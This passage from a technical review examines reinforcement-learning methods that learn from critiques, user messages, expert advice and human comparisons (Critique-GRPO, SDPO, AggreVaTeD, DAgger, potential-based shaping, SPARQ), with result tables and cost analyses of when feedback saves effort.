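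### Adding revisions to the group

Critique-GRPO, by Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind CHORD), puts revisions and first answers in the same group. It asks for revisions only when every first answer is wrong, then adds a few to the group, preferably correct ones, and compares all the answers with one shared average. It also gives extra weight to tokens in the revisions that the model finds unlikely, whereas CHORD gives such tokens less weight.

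The first test of critiques used questions that a GRPO-trained model had failed in all four attempts, which made up 29% of its training questions. Telling the model that it was wrong led to a correct revision for 7% of these questions, and adding the correct final answer did not help. Step-by-step critiques written by a model led to a correct revision for 55%, although only 60% of these critiques were valid.

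The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge after training Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuning on right revisions | 35.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 |
| Dr. GRPO, an improved version | 42.7 |
| GRPO, then fine-tuning on right revisions | 43.2 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only that the answer is wrong | 44.6 |
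| Critique-GRPO, told the right answer | 45.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1 |

The method scored about 2.5 points higher with full explanations than with only the word "incorrect". The weighting of unlikely tokens had an even larger effect. Without it, the method scored 44.0 with the same critiques.

A stronger critic was not essential here. Critiques from DeepCritic, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write them, led to a result of 48.0, slightly better than with GPT-4o. When another learner, Qwen3-8B, criticised its own answers, it averaged 68.1, compared with 68.3 in the main experiment and 64.5 for the best method without critiques.

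### Scoring the old answer again

A model can also learn from feedback without writing a revision. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have the model look again at its original answer with the feedback f in view. Each token's advantage is the change in its log-probability:

A = log π(token | x, f, earlier tokens) − log π(token | x, earlier tokens)

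Suppose an error message shows that a loop runs one step too far. If the faulty token had a probability of 0.6 before the message and 0.1 after it, its advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.8. Tokens unrelated to the message get an advantage near zero.

SDPO reached 48.8% on 131 recent programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback came from running the code. Training and testing seem to have used the same problems, with half of the test cases hidden during training, so the results measure how fast the model learned these problems more than how well it would do on new ones.

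Besides error messages, SDPO showed the model a successful solution from its other attempts at the same problem, if there was one. Partway through training, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

The approach also depends on the model's ability to spot its own mistakes. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that such losses do not guarantee a higher reward after each small step, even in ideal conditions. It proposes a loss that does if the re-scored distribution is better than the original. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports that re-scoring alone brought only modest gains for models that act as agents, and recommends predicting the feedback as well.

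Another way to assign credit within an answer is to convert critiques into rewards for particular phrases, though this discards the critiques' explanations. *Text2Grad* (2025) uses this method with annotations from GPT-4o, fewer than 3% of which were incorrect.

### Messages from real users

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to 14,000 logged conversations, using each user's next message as the feedback. For example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. When the model is given the complaint as context, it assigns the extra words a lower probability.

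| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | Conversations selected for feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

The gains are small, but the messages take no extra work to collect. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the model was learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3-4B on those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas SDPO raised it to 46.1.

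In examples where the next message was unrelated to the answer, the advantages were close to zero, so a change of topic did little harm. A user who deliberately encourages bad behaviour is a bigger problem, because the method cannot distinguish such messages from honest feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that a model could adapt to one user's tastes within 50 exchanges, but other language models simulated the users in those tests.

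### Wrong and unhelpful critiques

A model that learns to follow critiques may follow wrong ones too. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this risk for methods that train on the full text. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how critique quality affects a 14-billion-parameter model, using a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. The table shows how often at least one of 16 answers was right. For the "best" row they reused a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, where they could find one, and for the "worst" row they reused one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

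| Critique | Science questions (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| Worst | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Random | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Written for each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Best | 92.4 | 90.9 |

On the science questions, revising with the worst critiques gave no benefit. On the instruction task, the model gained ten points even with the worst critiques, which suggests that much of the improvement came from having a second try. The study had no baseline in which the model revised without a critique.

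An unsuitable critic can do more harm. In *CriticGEC* (2026), a study of Chinese grammar correction, critiques from a specially trained model raised the score from 19.0 to 46.4, while those from an untrained critic lowered it. When the learner was told only that an answer was wrong, it found slightly more errors but also changed much more text that was already correct.

A critique can be accurate and still not help. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gave the same critiques of written work to models of different sizes, and the larger models followed them more faithfully and improved more. Larger critics did not always help a given model more than smaller ones. Critiques of right answers also tend to contain little information. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025), a model judge gave its top rating for informativeness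 to 42.3% of model-written critiques of wrong answers, but to 4.2% of critiques of right ones.

Jin and colleagues train only on critiques that led to a correct revision and that a separate check found relevant. Training raised average accuracy on the instruction task from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end. The filter requires a way to tell whether a revision is correct, so using a weak critic still requires reliable answers or tests.

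## When the reported savings hold

A method can save rollouts by using more of something else. The Wargus learner fought extra battles to choose λ, the early preference learners ran dozens of rollouts that nobody watched, and UniIntervene learned from earlier recordings. The headline savings don't count these extra battles, rollouts and recordings. A fair comparison fixes a level of performance and counts everything each method used to reach it.

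| Cost | What belongs in the count |
|---|---|
| Environment steps | Every rollout, including those for exploration, testing and fitting a model |
| Human effort | Minutes as well as labels, including time spent watching, waiting and learning the system |
| Computation | Training time for the policy and for any reward model |
| Tuning | The runs that went into choosing settings, for both methods |
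| Earlier data | Demonstrations, recordings and the training of any expert |

The unguided baseline should also get every advantage that does not depend on human feedback. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, gave the baselines trained on the true reward the same initial exploration phase as the comparison-based methods, and tuned every algorithm separately for each task.

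A method that learns from human comparisons may still use the reward function for tuning, which can be easy to miss. Researchers usually choose settings by training several policies and checking which earns the highest true return. But people often use these methods because they have no reward function, so they would have to judge the candidate policies themselves, which takes more human time.

### The break-even rule

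Feedback pays when the trials it saves cost more than the human time it takes:

trial time saved × price of a robot-second > human time spent × price of a human-second

In the pendulum study by Celemin and colleagues, learning from people's corrections took 20 episodes to reach the performance that unguided search reached in about 140. At 10 seconds per episode, the corrections saved 1,200 seconds of robot time and took at most 200 seconds of the teacher's attention. Feedback therefore saves money if robot time costs more than a sixth as much as the teacher's time, or more than $5 an hour for a teacher paid $30 an hour. A real robot may well cost that much to run, but a simulated pendulum costs almost nothing.

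The 200 seconds do not include the time a teacher spends learning to give corrections. Ten minutes of practice would raise the human time to 800 seconds and the threshold from a sixth to two thirds, although a teacher who trains several robots needs to practise only once.

Unguided runs may also need a person, to reset the robot or stop it from breaking something. If an attendant is busy for a seventh of the 1,400 unguided seconds, as when one person looks after seven robots, both methods take 200 seconds of human time, and feedback is worthwhile whatever the robot costs. An attendant who has to watch a single robot throughout would spend 1,200 seconds more than the teacher.

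By this rule, a method that needs many human answers must also save many rollouts. The modest ZPG run described earlier used 2,000 rollouts and 111 hours of human comparisons. If each rollout takes ten seconds and robot time costs the same as human time, the run would have to save about 40,000 rollouts to break even.

The price of human time depends on who can give the feedback. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that someone who only judges actions does not need to know how to solve the task. That person may be cheaper to hire than someone who can drive the robot, even if each judgement gives the learner less information.

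The savings also depend on the target level of performance. On the two-joint arm, corrections saved many rollouts in reaching a fairly good policy, but none in reaching the better policy that unguided search eventually found.

### Why expert advice can save so much

In theory, the savings can be far larger than sevenfold. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) constructs a problem in which a learner chooses left or right at each branch of a tree and sees its score only at the end. With 20 levels, the tree has about a million states and 524,288 possible endings. A learner without help has to try the endings, many of them repeatedly if their scores vary at random.

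Suppose an expert can tell the learner which choice leads to the lower cost at each state it visits. If the first choice was wrong, the learner can rule out half the tree without exploring it. Each further attempt corrects at least one more choice on the path, so the learner finds the best path after at most 19 attempts. The total cost of its mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of states, whereas for any unguided method it grows at least as fast as the square root.

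AggreVaTeD turns this idea into a policy gradient. The expert supplies Q*(s,a), the expected future cost of taking action a and then following the expert. The learner visits states with its own policy and shifts probability there towards actions with a low Q*. If the expert's estimates are noisy but right on average, the learner's total loss in the tree still grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of states.

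The gap is smaller in general. For problems with S states, A actions and H steps, Sun and colleagues compare their guarantee with that of a near-optimal unguided algorithm and find that the two differ by a factor of about √(HAS), which is about 630 with 1,000 states, four actions and 100 steps. Both guarantees are for the worst case, so the gap on a real task could be quite different. The comparison also assumes that the expert's future costs stay small as the task gets longer.

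The analysis of the savings requires an optimal expert, and people are often suboptimal, as they were in the Q-OIL pilot. People also can't easily give a numerical estimate of an action's future cost. The expert can instead finish the task after the action is taken and use the resulting cost as the estimate, but this takes extra time and another partial rollout.

In the robot simulations, AggreVaTeD learned much faster than unguided policy gradients. It finished 25% above its expert on cart-pole and 5.8% above on the acrobot, and reached 97% of the expert's score on the one-legged Hopper. But the experts were also trained by reinforcement learning, and the comparison leaves out the trials this took, so it shows how quickly a second policy can learn once a good one exists.

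A test on reading handwritten algebra avoided this problem because the correct structure of each training equation was already known and could serve as the expert. AggreVaTeD scored 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning and 0.26 for reinforcement learning alone.

### When asking beats watching

Many experts can show what they would do but cannot say how much worse the alternatives are. DAgger, on which HG-DAgger is based, works with this weaker kind of advice. It runs the current policy, collects the expert's choice of the right action in every state the policy visited, adds these choices to the earlier ones and retrains the policy on the combined data.

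*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares this with copying recorded demonstrations. Let T be the number of steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε the policy's error rate on the states it trained on.

| Training states | Bound on extra cost | With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's | T²ε | 10 |
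| The policy's own | uTε | 0.1 × u |

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within about three steps, u is around 3 and the bound is 0.3 instead of 10. If a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff at the start, u can be as large as T. The two bounds are then equal, so asking for advice in the states the policy visits has no guaranteed advantage.

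These bounds take the error rate as given and don't say how many demonstrations it takes to reach it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, address that question for policies that copy recorded demonstrations using the ordinary supervised loss. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the policy class contains the expert's policy, the shortfall after n demonstrations is at most proportional to

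R log(number of candidate policies) / n

where R is the range of possible returns. The length of the task does not appear. In their experiments, on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not need more demonstrations either.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method can improve on this guarantee in general, even when mistakes are easy to recover from. This holds when samples are counted in whole trajectories and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Interaction can still help if the policy has separate parameters for each step. Foster and colleagues think it probably helps in practice too, for reasons that current theory does not capture well.

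The comparison changes when labels are counted individually. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) study STAGGER, a version of DAgger that runs the policy and asks the expert to label one randomly chosen visited state. Suppose an interactive label costs C times as much as a label from a recorded demonstration, and one wrong action lowers the expert's return by at most μ. For the same spending, STAGGER has a better guarantee than learning from recorded demonstrations when C is well below R/μ.

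For example, if returns range up to 100 and one mistake lowers the return by at most 5, R/μ is 20. At three times the price per label, STAGGER's bound is still about seven times lower. If one mistake can lower the return by the full 100, R/μ is 1 and the advantage disappears.

On several of four simulated robot tasks, STAGGER matched or beat copying with half as many labels, though its gains were smaller on the easier tasks. It used many more rollouts because it runs the policy afresh for each label, whereas a 1,000-step demonstration provides 1,000 labels. It is therefore better suited to a simulator that is easy to run, when expert labels are expensive, than to a real robot. Li and Zhang also tried starting with demonstrations and then asking for single labels, which beat either source alone in some tasks and at some label prices.

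### Biased advice and when it does lasting harm

DAgger can let the expert control some steps at first and then reduce that share to zero, but the training labels still come from the expert and include the expert's mistakes.

A simple example shows why a constant bias matters. Suppose a parameter has task cost (θ − 3)², but the teacher thinks 5 is the best value. If the learner minimises

(θ − 3)² + w(θ − 5)²

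it settles at (3 + 5w)/(1 + w). This is 4 when w = 1 and 3.18 when w = 0.1. More trials will not bring it any closer to 3. Reducing w to zero during training removes the error, provided the search can still move away from where the advice led it. CueLearner does something similar by switching off its correction model after a set number of episodes.

There is one form of added reward that does not have to fade. Let Φ(s) be any score for how promising a state is, and replace the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

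r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. When the learner adds up discounted rewards over a rollout, every Φ term except the first cancels, as long as the rollout never ends or Φ is zero where it ends. Every policy's return from the starting state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999.

Shaping removes the praise loops described earlier, in which a robot one step from its goal received more reward by pacing back and forth than by reaching it. Let the potential Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

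| Move | Added reward |
|---|---|
| From two steps away to one | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| From one step away to two | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 |
| From one step away into the goal | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Stepping back and then forward earns −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, and repeating this forever is worth 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1. Entering the goal is also worth 1. The added reward favours neither, so the choice depends only on the task's own reward. With plain praise for every forward step, this pacing was worth 4.7.

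To use this result, people would have to rate situations, because praise for an action does not generally have the required form. The result also guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that learning is faster. A misleading Φ can slow the search or leave it stuck at a poor local optimum.

*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) uses an expert's estimate of each state's value as Φ. If the estimate is exact, the learner only has to choose the action with the best immediate shaped reward. If the estimate is wrong by ε, this greedy choice can fall short of the best policy by about γε/(1 − γ). Optimising over k steps instead reduces the shortfall to at most about γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ).

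| Steps optimised | Shortfall at γ = 0.99, as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 10 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 |

A learner that looks further ahead is less affected by the expert's errors, but its search becomes harder and it saves fewer samples. If it looks far enough ahead, the search is as hard as the original problem.

Accurate feedback can also mislead a learner that misinterprets it. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that Convergent COACH can behave sub-optimally whether the feedback is based on rewards, a target policy or advantages. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

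### Simulated teachers with human faults

Most of the experiments on comparisons used programs as teachers, which makes it possible to repeat a test many times. The usual program always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. B-Pref adds five teachers with one weakness or habit each:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, so it often errs on close pairs |
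| Forgetful | Gives a step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |
| Tie-giving | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

In a 50-step clip, the forgetful teacher bases about 65% of its judgement on the last ten steps. This teacher would greatly overrate a policy that starts badly and ends well.

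Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a PPO-based version of the 2017 reward-model method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from correct answers but often did poorly with the inconsistent and mistaken teachers. Label smoothing, a standard way to make a model less confident in each label, did not solve the problem.

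On the four-legged walking task, teachers that skipped some comparisons or called some ties were more useful than the one that always picked the better clip. When two clips are nearly equal, a forced choice gives the reward model a correct label but no information about how small the difference is. An interface that only lets people choose one clip or the other might therefore fail to record some of what they know.

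These teachers are still simpler than people, because each has only one weakness and behaves the same way throughout the experiment. A method's measured tolerance for errors can also vary between experiments. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* reports that storing past corrections helped D-COACH even when many of the signals were wrong, whereas D-COACH tolerated few wrong signals in the PPMP experiments.

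### Scripted and human labels compared

Some studies repeat an experiment with people. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so for VOTP, a method that learns from existing recordings and ten labelled comparisons per task.

VOTP uses a model pretrained on videos of everyday human activities to measure how similar two clips look. It then matches unlabelled clips with labelled ones using optimal transport, which finds the matching with the lowest total dissimilarity. If one clip resembles those the teacher preferred and another resembles those the teacher rejected, VOTP labels the first as better. It labels 10,000 or 50,000 pairs this way, drops the uncertain labels and fits a reward model to the rest.

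The table compares labels from a program with labels from people. The first three rows are normalised scores and the next four are success rates. The "zero reward" column shows how the same policy-learning algorithm performed when the reward was zero at every step.

| Task | Zero reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay data | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
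| Walker, medium-expert data | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

With human labels, the policies kept about 87% of the average gain over training with zero reward. The two walker tasks account for the whole drop, and the average on the other five rose from 75.2 to 75.6. On the walker's medium-expert recordings, the score fell 17 points, to below that of a policy trained with no reward, although Luu and colleagues call the drop on the walker slight. With only ten labels, a few unusual answers can affect thousands of the labels that VOTP generates from them.

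Four people who did not work in robotics provided the human labels for the robot-arm tasks, and those for the walking and hopping tasks came from an earlier dataset. Scripted labels are not always better than human ones. On a second set of hopper recordings, Luu and colleagues used human labels for the main experiment because no method worked with scripted labels, even with many of them.

The saving in human time is modest, at about an hour. Without the generated labels, ordinary reward learning needed about 1,000 answers on the robot-arm tasks to match training on the true reward. At four seconds each, 1,000 answers take 67 minutes, compared with 40 seconds for ten. VOTP takes about 20 minutes to process 50,000 clips, and training the policy takes about another hour and a half. A competing method that also used few labels needed about two days per run.

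The earlier comparisons by Christiano and colleagues and by Wout and colleagues also had mixed results, so a simulated teacher can make a method look better or worse than it would with people.

### Asking only when progress stops

A learner with a fixed number of questions has to decide when to ask them. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule called SPARQ. The learner asks for help only if all three conditions hold:

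- Performance has fallen by more than a set amount, or has not improved for a set number of steps.
- Some of the budget remains.
- Enough steps have passed since the last request.

The suggested settings are a patience of one to two typical episodes and a waiting period that keeps the average request rate within the budget. At each request, the expert chooses the action for that step.

The test used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program as the expert. Each method trained for 50,000 steps.

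| Rule | Success | Requests per success | Return after a charge of 0.05 per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0 | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

SPARQ halved the number of requests for help compared with always asking, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task is so simple that help is about equally useful at any time. The policy receives the cube's coordinates and outputs coordinates for the gripper, so it mostly has to learn to copy its input. They also leave a test over several random seeds to future work. The experiment therefore supports asking less often, but it does not show that waiting for progress to stop is a good way to decide when to ask.

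The penalty per request was too small to affect the ranking. It subtracted less than 0.1 from a return of nearly 200, and always asking still scored higher than SPARQ. By this measure, SPARQ would score higher only if the penalty were about 9 points of return per request, or 180 times the one used.

Muraleedharan and Anamika say their reward follows the principles of potential-based shaping. It adds a feedback term to the task's reward and subtracts a penalty for each request. These terms do not generally cancel over a rollout, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply to the formula as a whole.

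SPARQ also needs a measure of progress, such as the return or the distance to the goal. A learner that relies on a reward model could use the predicted reward instead, but that reward can keep rising while the policy gets worse.

Varying the number of questions over time seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues kept the total the same and compared asking questions at a steady rate with asking more early or more later. Neither alternative brought a large gain on most tasks.

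Reducing the number of requests does not always reduce human time proportionally. If a person answers 30 five-second questions during a ten-minute session, the answers take two and a half minutes, but the person may be unable to do anything else for the other seven and a half. The break-even rule should then include all ten minutes. Collecting the questions into batches would free that time, but the policy would run longer without help. Waiting can also discourage people, as it did with the Wargus learner.

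### Tired teachers and teachers who disagree

People may give worse answers as a session goes on, so the number of answers can overstate how much information the learner received. Suppose a person's error rate on yes-or-no questions rises from 5% to 20%. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the information in each answer falls from 0.71 bits to 0.28, so it takes about five later answers to replace two earlier ones. Muraleedharan and Anamika mention fatigue as a reason to ask less often, but they used a simulated expert that did not tire.

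Several teachers can share the work and correct one another's random mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but each question needs three labels instead of one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the learner, which may learn more from single labels on three different questions.

Voting cannot resolve a real difference in taste between teachers. If 60% of teachers prefer a fast gait and 40% a smooth one, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all their answers gives a small gap of 0.41 in favour of the fast gait. The gap would be the same if every teacher slightly preferred the fast gait and answered inconsistently. More answers make the estimate more precise, but they cannot distinguish the two cases unless the learner records who gave each answer.
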